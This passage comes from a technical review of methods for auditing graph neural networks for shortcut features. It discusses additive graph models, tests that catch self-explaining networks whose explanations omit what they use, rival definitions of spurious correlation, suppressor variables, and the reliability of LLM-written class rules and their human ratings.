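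For example, suppose the curve for "insulin" is 0 if the word is absent and 2 if it is present, and the distance weight is 1 for the paper itself and 0.5 for its direct neighbours. Containing the word adds 2 to a paper's score. If two of its four neighbours contain the word, they add 2 × (0.5/4) × 2 = 0.5. Anyone with the curves can do this calculation for any paper, so no attribution method is needed.

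Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a GNAN on PubMed, and they list its three classes as type 1, type 2 and gestational diabetes. The distance curves showed that the model mainly used nearby papers. The absence of the word "insulin" revealed little about a paper's class, but the word's effect grew with its frequency and differed between gestational diabetes and the other two types. The model also learned that papers on type 1 diabetes, and the papers linked to them, seldom mention "children". An auditor should question this, because type 1 diabetes often begins in childhood. The model may have picked up an oddity of the dataset, or a class may have been given the wrong name.

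Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also describe how a user could debug a GNAN that predicts whether molecules cause mutations. Its curves show that calcium atoms raise the score. If chemists knew that calcium has the opposite effect, they would see the error immediately and could correct it. This example is hypothetical, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues did not test it with chemists. For one molecule, the model highlighted a carbon ring, which they regard as well known for causing mutations. Sui and colleagues use carbon rings as their example of a shortcut, so even an exact explanation of a prediction doesn't establish whether the features behind it are legitimate.

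The molecule model has only 14 atom types, so its curves fit in one figure. A GNAN for PubMed has 1,500 feature curves, and one for Cora would have 10,031. An auditor would still need to rank them, perhaps by how much each curve varies over the values that occur in the data.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that GNAN was about as accurate as ordinary GNNs. It reached 81.1% on Cora, where the others ranged from 80.0% to 83.1%, and 86.9% on PubMed, where GraphSAGE reached 88.4%. But training a GNAN does not help explain a GCN that is already in use, so an organisation would have to replace its model to benefit from the curves.

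### Three channels instead of a product

Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, argue that GNAN's explanations are harder to read than they seem. Their main objection is that GNAN multiplies feature effects by distance effects. If a feature's effect is 3 + x and the distance effect is 2 + u, the product is

$$(3+x)(2+u) = 6 + 2x + 3u + xu$$

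The product of a feature curve and a distance curve contains a constant, an effect of the feature alone, an effect of distance alone and a joint effect, but the two curves do not show them separately. The scale of the curves is also arbitrary, because doubling every feature curve in a class and halving that class's distance curve leaves all predictions the same. This doesn't change the ranking of features within a class, because they all share one distance curve. But each class has its own distance curve, so the heights of feature curves are hard to compare across classes.

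The distance-only term could hide a shortcut. In the molecule model, the effects of all the absent atom types add up to about −5.7, a sum that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call the bias. In their formula, every atom contributes the bias multiplied by that atom's distance weights. If only distance 0 counted, with a weight of 1, the bias would add −57 to the score of a 10-atom molecule and −113 to that of a 20-atom molecule. The model could therefore use a molecule's size to predict its label, and the curves for the atom types would still look normal.

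Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also object that GNAN's node scores are blurred. Suppose node u has a feature effect of 1, its neighbour v has 0, and the distance weights are 1 for the node itself and 0.5 for a neighbour. Adding up what each node receives gives v a score of 0.5, although the whole effect comes from u. However, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also give a formula for what each node sends out, which gives u 1.5 and v 0, so the problem depends on which sum the user reads.

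A remaining objection to GNAN is that distances between nodes don't capture all of a graph's structure. For example, two six-node graphs can both have three nodes at distance 1 and two at distance 2 from every node, though only one contains triangles. If all the nodes have the same features, GNAN gives both graphs the same score, so it could not use triangles either as a shortcut or as legitimate evidence.

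G-NAMRFF, a 2025 extension of GNAN, mixes the features in a different place. It first combines each feature's values across a neighbourhood and then applies a curve to the result:

$$h_i = \sum_k g_k\big((H_G X)_{ik}\big), \qquad H_G = \sum_r \alpha_r L^r$$

$X$ is the feature table, $L$ is a matrix that compares each node with its neighbours, and the weights $\alpha_r$ determine how far information travels. The curve $g_k$ shows the effect of the combined value, so we can't tell from it whether a word came from the paper itself or from its neighbours.

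The model that Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues propose, AMIGA, keeps the effects apart. It first searches the training graphs for motifs, which are small patterns that occur more often than in randomly rewired graphs. It then describes each node $v$ by its features $x_v$ and by a list $c_v$ that records how often the node takes part in each motif. The score of a graph is

$$s(G) = \beta_0 + \sum_v \big[F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)B(c_v)\big]$$

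$F$ is the feature channel, $S$ is the structure channel, and the product $AB$ is the interaction channel. AMIGA subtracts each curve's average over the training data to prevent constants from moving between channels. It averages within each graph first, so that large graphs do not count more than small ones.

A ranking of features alone can miss much of what determines a molecule's score. In one molecule, the feature channel adds up to −0.70, the structure channel to 0.12 and the interaction channel to −2.25, which with the constant of 0.67 gives a score of −2.16. Three bromine atoms account for most of the interaction, at −0.64 each, because they take part in a particular motif. The same motif raises the score when it involves fluorine. A list of atom types would include bromine's own effect but omit the larger effect that depends on its position.

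The table compares AMIGA with GNAN and with the best of three ordinary networks on six of the ten datasets. Scores for the first four datasets are AUCs (higher is better), and scores for the last two are average errors (lower is better).

| Dataset | GNAN | AMIGA | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.751 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| NCI1 | 0.651 | 0.768 | 0.868 |
| PROTEINS | 0.821 | 0.733 | 0.811 |
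| PTC-MR | 0.501 | 0.574 | 0.593 |
| BA-Reg 1 (artificial) | 372.1 | 4.2 | 108.4 |
| QM9-α | 2.66 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

AMIGA did better than GNAN on eight of the ten datasets and better than G-NAMRFF on nine. It beat every ordinary network on the two artificial datasets, but the best ordinary network beat it on all eight real ones. GNAN also did much worse against GIN here than in the paper that introduced it. That paper reported accuracies on Mutagenicity of 72.2% for GNAN and 69.4% for GIN, whereas here GNAN scored 0.751 and GIN 0.868. The tests used different measures and data splits, but the reversal casts doubt on the claim that readable models lose little accuracy.

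On the two artificial datasets, where the important nodes are known, AMIGA ranked them almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00. Integrated Gradients applied to a GIN scored 0.88 and 0.22. The 0.22 is far worse than random ranking, but it could reflect how the GIN solved the task rather than a fault in the attribution.

AMIGA has been tested only on whole graphs, so its performance on a citation network is unknown. Its explanations also depend on whether features vary separately in the data. If every triangle contained a purple node and purple nodes appeared nowhere else, AMIGA could attribute the class to the colour, the triangle or their combination and make the same predictions on the training data.

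### Self-explaining networks that hide what they use

Additive models are readable because their explanations contain the whole calculation. In a self-explaining GNN, one part of the network, the extractor, selects a small subgraph as the explanation, and another part, the classifier, makes the prediction from that subgraph. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subgraph may not contain everything the network used, because the extractor sees the whole graph.

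In their example, a graph contains red and blue nodes, and its label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are unrelated to the label. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if there are at least as many red ones and the violet node otherwise. The classifier learns that green means one class and violet the other. The network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes that determine the label.

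Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution can achieve the lowest possible loss for five kinds of self-explaining GNN. One of them is CAL, so the part of a graph that CAL labels as causal may be unrelated to the prediction. They argue that the problem also affects node classification, where a network could count a node's red and blue neighbours and report a green or violet one.

Common checks can miss the failure. For example, the extractor might select the green node in a graph with four red nodes, three blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. A deletion test removes everything except the green node and runs the network again. The graph now has zero red and zero blue nodes, so the extractor selects green again, the prediction stays the same, and the explanation passes the test.

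Their alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation $R$ and tries many different selections from the rest of the graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole network, including the extractor, and $d$ measures how much the prediction changes. One selection keeps the green and violet nodes, one red node and all three blue nodes. Blue is now more common than red, so the prediction changes and EST rejects the explanation. Trying every selection would take too long, so in practice the program tests a limited number.

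Misleading explanations also appeared in networks that Azzolin and colleagues trained normally. The table shows how often EST and the deletion test rejected the explanations of three such networks, called SMGNN, GSAT and DIR.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by deletion test | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | green and violet nodes |
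| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | background pixels |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | the digit |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | emotional words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | the whole sentence |

The same network can give useful explanations on one dataset and misleading ones on another. For example, SMGNN highlighted emotional words in sentences but the background in images of digits. Azzolin and colleagues adjusted the settings to favour short explanations and added a separate comma and full stop to every sentence, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use. Developers can also deliberately produce misleading explanations to hide what a model relies on.

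EST can reject a good explanation if the network reacts oddly to an incomplete graph. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to trust a false explanation. EST also does not detect explanations that contain too much. GSAT's explanations of the sentences passed every time because they left nothing out, so they would not help an auditor find one suspicious word.

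## Judging whether a feature is linked to its label by meaning

Edits and attributions can show that a model relies on "toronto", but not whether it should. For this last step of the audit, Sahoo and Mishra propose flagging any feature that has high importance but no clear semantic relationship to the class label. This assumes that related words are reliable evidence and unrelated words are not, which is false for two of the four words in this table.

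| Word and class | Looks related to the class | Reliable evidence for the class | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reward", Reinforcement Learning | yes | yes | passes, correctly |
| "toronto", Neural Networks | no | no | flagged, correctly |
| "connectionist", Neural Networks | yes | no | passes, wrongly |
| "streptozotocin", experimental diabetes | not to most people | yes | flagged, wrongly |

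"Connectionist" was a common term for neural-network research in the 1980s and 1990s but later became rare. A model that relied heavily on it would do well on test papers from the same period and worse on newer ones, but an auditor would accept the word because it belongs to the topic. A topical word can also indicate which journal a paper appeared in rather than its subject. If a journal prints "neural" at the top of every page, the word will appear even in its papers on other subjects.

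Streptozotocin is a drug that researchers use to give laboratory animals diabetes by destroying their insulin-producing cells. Its name in a paper is strong evidence that the paper is about experimental diabetes, which Sahoo and Mishra list as one of PubMed's three classes. An auditor who has never heard of the drug could easily mistake it for a chemical that appears in the training papers by chance.

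The result also depends on having the right class names. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues list gestational diabetes as a PubMed class instead of experimental diabetes, so at least one of the two lists must be wrong. An auditor who expected papers about pregnancy would flag a drug given to laboratory animals, even if the model was using it correctly.

A word can also look related and be unreliable purely by chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) calculates how many words will correlate with a label even though they carry no information about it. The expected number is at least

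$$V\left(1 - \Phi(\gamma/\sigma)\right)$$

where $V$ is the number of uninformative words, $\gamma$ is how strong a correlation must be to count, $\sigma$ is the typical size of a chance correlation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\gamma$ is twice $\sigma$, then 1,433 uninformative words, as many as Cora's whole vocabulary, would produce about 33 such correlations, and the 8,415 features of Coauthor-Physics would produce about 191. Some of these words will happen to suit the class. If "gradient" is unusually common in the 20 labelled papers on Theory, nobody reading the profile will suspect an accident.

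### Rival definitions of a spurious feature

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it does not reflect cause and effect. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes such correlations as coincidental or due to a third variable that affects both of the correlated ones. "Toronto" fits this description because where researchers work influences both their topic and the address on their papers.

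*Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, applies the causal definition to classifiers. A feature is non-causal if it often occurs with a class but neither causes the class nor results from it, and it becomes spurious when the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. Under this definition, "streptozotocin" is legitimate, because working on experimental diabetes leads authors to mention the drug. But "connectionist" is legitimate too, because the topic led authors to use the word, though later authors stopped using it.

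A non-causal feature can also be useful. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so a model could predict tides fairly well from how bright the nights are.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. Very few papers relied on causality. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some papers gave several reasons.

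| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

GRAFT's rule uses relevance, but Bell and Wang object that relevance depends on which labels the dataset has. In one of their examples, a photograph shows an angler holding a tench, and the angler counts as irrelevant because the dataset has a label only for the fish. Similarly, "protein" looks like a shortcut for Neural Networks in Cora, but it would be a natural clue if the dataset had a class for computational biology.

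Human expectation is also a weak standard because people often want a model to outperform them, and a model that does so may use evidence they overlook. Judging the model by what a person would use then penalises it for using evidence that improves its performance.

Performance on new data is easier to test, but someone has to choose the data. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible setting, so requiring complete generality would make every feature spurious. An auditor can make the standard usable by naming a setting, such as papers published after the training data. "Connectionist" would probably fail that test and "streptozotocin" would pass. "Toronto" might pass too if the university keeps producing papers on neural networks, so a word can pass the test and have nothing to do with the topic.

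Some features are related to the label by meaning and stable on new data, but a model still should not use them. Bell and Wang give the example of programs that detect toxic comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so words such as "gay" are correlated with toxicity in many datasets. But a model that relies on these words will also penalise harmless comments that mention the groups. Tests of meaning and tests on new data may miss this problem, so the auditor also has to consider what happens to people when the model is wrong.

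Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a signal has a meaningful connection to the process that generated the data, including how the labels were assigned. Suppose librarians sorted papers into topics by the conference where each appeared. The conference's name would then be closely connected to the labels, though it might have little to do with a paper's subject. Whether the model should use the name depends on whether it is meant to reproduce the librarians' decisions or to identify topics.

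### Judging words one at a time

The closest counterpart to GRAFT's last step comes from text classification. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained simple classifiers on film reviews, book reviews and online comments, and extracted the words with the largest weights. For film reviews, these included "enjoyable" and "boring", but also "spielberg" on the positive side and "seagal", an action-film actor's name, on the negative side, where it had a larger weight than "failure".

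Two people labelled each word as genuine or spurious. They counted a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. The annotators agreed on about 96% of the words and disagreed mainly because they differed in how well they knew slang and abbreviations. "Streptozotocin" poses the same problem, since it looks meaningless to someone who doesn't know the word.

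Wang and Culotta then tried to predict these judgements automatically. For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, their program finds the most similar context $s^*$ with a different word in its place, and compares the two labels:

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,:\,w \in s}\left(y_s - y_{s^*}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences containing $w$, and $y$ is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one. In one pair, a sentence containing "refreshing" is positive and its matched sentence containing "rare" is negative, which contributes 2. In another, a sentence about Spielberg's direction and its match about Kevin are both positive, which contributes 0. Good matches are often unavailable, so the program combines this average with other measurements, including how similar the matched contexts are. Trained on 200 to 300 labelled words, it separated genuine from spurious words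 with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5.

This approach would be harder to use on Cora. A word like "boring" expresses a negative opinion on its own, but few single words determine a paper's topic. For example, "learning" is part of the name Reinforcement Learning but barely helps to distinguish one class of machine-learning paper from another. Cora's features also don't record word order, so a program would have to match whole papers with similar vocabularies instead of sentences. Even a perfect version would accept "connectionist", which is a genuine sign of the topic in the papers where it occurs.

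A second dataset can help show whether a word like "connectionist" is linked to its label by meaning. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) first finds the words that matter most to a model, then compares them across datasets and tests them by changing the text. An auditor of a citation model could run the model on papers from another decade and check whether "connectionist" still helps it classify them.

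In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe BiasSeeker, a program that looks for shortcuts in encrypted internet traffic, where a model might have to identify the app that sent a packet. They treat a named field in the data as a potential shortcut if it is strongly associated with the label, has no causal or technical connection to it, and behaves differently in other environments. For instance, timestamps can identify mobile apps in one dataset but become useless on devices that randomise them.

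If a word had to meet all these conditions to be flagged, "streptozotocin" would correctly be left alone, because the drug remains good evidence in new papers. But "connectionist" wouldn't be flagged either, because its meaning is related to its class. An auditor would do better to record the answers separately, so that a word that fails on new data can raise concern even if its meaning looks right.

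BiasSeeker picks out suspicious fields from the data without using a trained model. Wang, Xie and colleagues then hide or transform those fields and measure how a classifier's performance changes. The search relies on the argument that any shortcut must be statistically associated with the label. That is true of shortcuts, but models can also rely on features that have no such association.

### Features that help without predicting the class

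A suppressor variable is a feature that says nothing about the label by itself but helps the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose the features are word counts, and papers on reinforcement learning use "learning" once while other papers never do. One publisher prints a footer that adds one "learning" and one "copyright". Half the papers in every class have this footer. A model can identify the class perfectly by subtracting the count of "copyright" from the count of "learning":

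| Paper | Count of "learning" | Count of "copyright" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no footer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, footer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other topic, no footer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other topic, footer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives "copyright" an attribution of −1 on reinforcement-learning papers with the footer and 0 on those without it. Its mean absolute attribution for the class is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for "learning", so it could easily enter the profile. An auditor would flag it because copyright has nothing to do with reinforcement learning. Deleting the word would seem to confirm this, since the scores of papers on other topics that have the footer would rise from 0 to 1.

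But "copyright" is equally common in every class, so it doesn't predict any of them and isn't a shortcut. Removing it from the data and retraining would make the model worse. The auditor can avoid mistaking such a word for a shortcut by comparing how often it occurs in each class. The audit should still note a suppressor like "copyright", because it can fail too. If the publisher removed "learning" from its footer but kept "copyright", reinforcement-learning papers with the footer would drop to 0.

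Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common explanation methods behave in a two-feature version of this problem. The first feature contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains only noise. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The best classifier gives the features weights in the ratio

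$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If $c$ is 0.9, $s_1$ is 3 and $s_2$ is 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times as large as the informative feature's. Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and the usual versions of Shapley values all assign importance to the suppressor. Masking and shuffling do too, so an auditor can't use them to rule out a suppressor.

Wilming and colleagues warn that looking only at the top of a ranking won't generally solve the problem. In their example, GRAFT's ranking does somewhat better than a ranking by weights, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's value. (The formula they print squares the values, which doesn't follow from their own definition of the method.) With a zero baseline, the suppressor's mean absolute attribution is a constant times $|c|\,s_1$, while the informative feature's is at least the same constant times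 $s_1$. Averaged over many cases, the suppressor therefore never ranks above the feature it corrects. But in a profile of 1,433 words, it could still rank above many other informative words.

Researchers disagree about whether assigning importance to a suppressor is an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) also criticises popular attribution methods for assigning importance to suppressors. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the world, but an auditor wants to know what the model uses, and the model in the example does use "copyright". The attribution is therefore correct, but it isn't evidence that the word predicts the class.

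To remove suppressors from an explanation of a linear model, one can replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the footer example, "copyright" then scores exactly 0. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended this idea to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, transforms the weights of a simple local approximation. It reduced false positives on a benchmark with known answers.

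For an audit, the covariance has the opposite weakness, because it can be positive for a word that the model ignores, just as a frequency count can be high for one. If every reinforcement-learning paper also contained "agent" but the model gave that word no weight, its covariance with the output would still be positive. The covariance is therefore more useful as a second column beside the attribution than as a replacement for it. A shortcut should have both a high attribution and a clear association with the class.

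### How people judged features in ImageNet

The most developed procedure for having people judge features comes from image recognition. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They called a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, such as fingers in pictures of a Band-Aid.

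Their features were neurons in the next-to-last layer of a network trained to resist small changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks often respond to something a person can recognise. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight for the class and kept the five highest-scoring neurons. This is much like a class profile, with neurons in place of words. Doing this for 232 classes gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

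Neurons don't come with descriptions, so Singla and Feizi showed people what each one responded to. Workers on a crowdsourcing site saw the five images that activated the neuron most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and versions of the images that exaggerated the feature. They also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary pictures of it. They decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each pair of class and feature. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious.

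The workers classified 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary network relied on these features by adding noise to the highlighted regions. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise on any spurious feature lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any core feature lowered it by less than 5%.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the procedure to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 features spurious, including all five features in each of 15 classes. The expansion also exposed a limit of the definition. A flame counts as spurious because it isn't part of a matchstick, but it is good evidence that a matchstick is present, especially when its brightness hides the stick.

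The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to flowers, which is core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies. So an auditor can't use one list of suspicious words for a whole dataset. In Cora, "chromosome" belongs in the Genetic Algorithms profile, but it would need an explanation if it appeared at the top of the Theory profile.

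Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of five judges has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But voting increases the error rate when most people don't know the word. If only one person in five knows what streptozotocin is and everyone else rejects it, a majority of five judges chosen at random is wrong about 94% of the time. For technical words, one expert is more useful than five such judges.

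Asking whether a feature lies inside the main object works for images but not for words. A person can see whether a highlighted region of a photograph lies inside the duck, but a paper's topic has no such location. The nearest equivalent would be to separate the main text from addresses, headers and footers, but Cora's features record only whether a word occurs somewhere in a paper. "Toronto" in an author's address and "toronto" in the description of a dataset set the same feature to 1.

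An auditor can copy the use of examples. For each highly ranked word, the judges could see five papers where it had the largest attribution, with the word highlighted in the original text. They would then decide whether it described the subject, the publication or something else. The examples would show that "toronto" comes from addresses, and what researchers use streptozotocin for if a judge doesn't know.

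Examples are even more important when features have no names. Some versions of graph datasets identify features only by number, and nobody can tell from "word_42" whether the feature is related in meaning to a class. Reading the papers that contain the feature may reveal what it stands for, if the original text is still available. Otherwise, the auditor can test whether the feature is stable on new data but can't apply GRAFT's rule.

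### Rules written by a language model

In GRAFT's final stage, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the top 15 features for a class with their scores and writes a rule of two or three sentences. It then reviews the rule against the features and rewrites it if necessary. The final rule for Cora's Reinforcement Learning class describes the vocabulary of sequential decision-making, including "reward", "policy" and "agent".

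A summary of the top features is easier to read than a ranking, but it can hide the words an auditor is looking for, which are those that don't fit the class. The prompt contains the class name, background on the dataset, and an instruction to give the key themes that the top features suggest. It has no instruction to report words that don't fit, so the language model may well leave out a surname in fourth place because it isn't a theme. None of the 16 rules that Sahoo and Mishra print mentions a word that looks out of place, but the rules appear without the 15 features behind them, so readers can't check whether anything is missing.

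Some details in the rules can't have come from the feature list, because the prompt, as printed, lists only the features of the class being described. The CiteSeer rule for databases gives the class's stability as above 0.95, and the one for human-computer interaction gives its agreement between architectures. Other rules compare the class with the profiles of its neighbours. These details may have come from the dataset background, which Sahoo and Mishra don't print, or the language model may have made them up.

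The rules also contain "hidden units" and "decision tree", although each of Cora's features is a single word. The model probably joined separate words into familiar phrases. That is harmless here, but an auditor should always read the list itself, because a rule is an interpretation of the profile.

### What the human ratings measure

Sahoo and Mishra asked graduate students and collaborators to rate 34 rules from five datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters saw the dataset's name, the class, the top five features and the rule. They judged whether the rule described the class correctly and whether it would be useful for auditing a model. For Cora and CiteSeer, they also rated how specific and complete the rules were. The last column gives the description of the feature names from the paper's table of ratings.

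| Dataset | Rules | Accuracy | Usefulness for auditing | Feature names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 6 | 4.38 | 4.17 | readable |
| Cora | 7 | 4.48 | 4.23 | readable |
| PubMed | 3 | 4.57 | 4.38 | anonymous |
| Computers | 10 | 4.59 | 4.46 | anonymous |
| Photo | 8 | 4.79 | 4.52 | anonymous |

The paper contradicts itself about which datasets have readable features. The main text gives PubMed and the two Amazon datasets (Computers and Photo) as examples of readable features, but the next paragraph describes the features of all three as anonymous. The appendix first lists all five datasets as readable, but the caption of the ratings table limits this to Cora and CiteSeer.

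If the caption is correct, the ratings are evidence against the method. The three datasets with anonymous features scored higher than the other two on both measures. A language model that receives "word_42" and the class name can only write its rule from the class name and the background. The printed rule for type 1 diabetes mentions "autoantibody" and "islet", which a model could supply from general medical knowledge. High scores for such rules would mean that raters liked descriptions that were not based on the GNN. The gap could have other causes, since consumer product categories may be easier to describe than research fields. If the feature names were readable, it is unclear why the raters skipped specificity and completeness for these datasets.

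Shuffling the features would show whether the ratings depend more on the class name or on the profile. The experimenters could give the language model the correct class name with 15 words from another class, or with random words, and ask people to rate the result. If the scores stayed above 4, the class name would matter more. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that they did not include this control.

The raters also hardly agreed on which rules were better. Cohen's kappa was 0.08 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06. Both measures are 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Sahoo and Mishra explain that 93% of all ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. They prefer to measure agreement by the share of pairs of ratings within one point of each other, which was 86.9%.

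Sahoo and Mishra correctly explain why kappa and alpha are low, but the concentration of high ratings also distorts their alternative measure, agreement within one point. Any two ratings of 4 or 5 are within one point of each other. If 93% of ratings are 4 or 5, two unrelated ratings will both be in that range 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the agreement observed. Sahoo and Mishra conclude that the low kappa and alpha reflect the high quality of the rules. The raters may have found all the rules good, but lenient raters who barely looked at the features would have produced the same numbers.

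A more basic problem is that the accuracy question favours rules that omit shortcuts. Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, how well it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, how well it matches what people expect. Suppose a model recognises neural-network papers mainly by the word "toronto". A faithful rule would mention Toronto, so raters would mark it down as a poor description of neural networks. They would give a high score to a rule that discussed layers and training instead.

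The usefulness ratings record whether people thought a rule would help in an audit, not whether it did. When Adebayo and colleagues gave 200 people a practical task instead, those who received no warning did not reliably reject models that relied on a shortcut.

### Language models as judges of relevance

An auditor could also have a language model judge the words directly instead of describing them. The model would cover more technical vocabulary than most auditors know, so it would be less likely to flag "streptozotocin". But that breadth also makes it easier to find a connection for any word. For example, the model could correctly explain that "toronto" appears in the profile because much neural-network research has come from Toronto, but this wouldn't make the word a sound basis for classification.

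Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, use a language model before training. Their method predicts a node's class from how strongly the node matches a set of phrases, such as research themes. The language model proposes phrases for each class from a description of the dataset and from sample nodes. Han and colleagues recognise that some of its suggestions may be irrelevant or spurious, so they learn a weight $g_j$ for each phrase $j$ by minimising

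$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_j |g_j|$$

The first term is the classification loss, and the second penalises every phrase the model uses, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Phrases that don't help predict the label lose their weight, but a good shortcut would keep its weight because it does help. For example, if the language model picked up from the sample papers that they came from Toronto and generated that as a phrase, the formula wouldn't remove it. The main protection is that a language model working from class descriptions is unlikely to generate such a phrase.

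An auditor who wants a second opinion could ask a language model which words in the profile don't belong with the others, withholding the class name so that it would be harder for the model to invent a connection to the class. The auditor should first test the model by inserting surnames and cities into some profiles and leaving others unchanged. The model would need to find most of the inserted words without flagging many legitimate ones. Some of the unchanged profiles should contain technical terms like "streptozotocin", since these are the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

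In the node classifiers discussed so far, attribution has revealed only shortcut features that researchers planted, such as inserted words, which are a substitute for shortcuts that arise naturally. In image classifiers, attribution has also pointed to shortcuts that nobody planted. When Wang, Moayeri and colleagues applied the Salient ImageNet procedure to a collection of celebrity portraits, they expected a hair-colour classifier to rely on gender, the known problem with that dataset. But the highlighted regions covered faces instead of hair, and the people in the top images for each hair colour appeared to be of the same race. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported this association in that dataset before.
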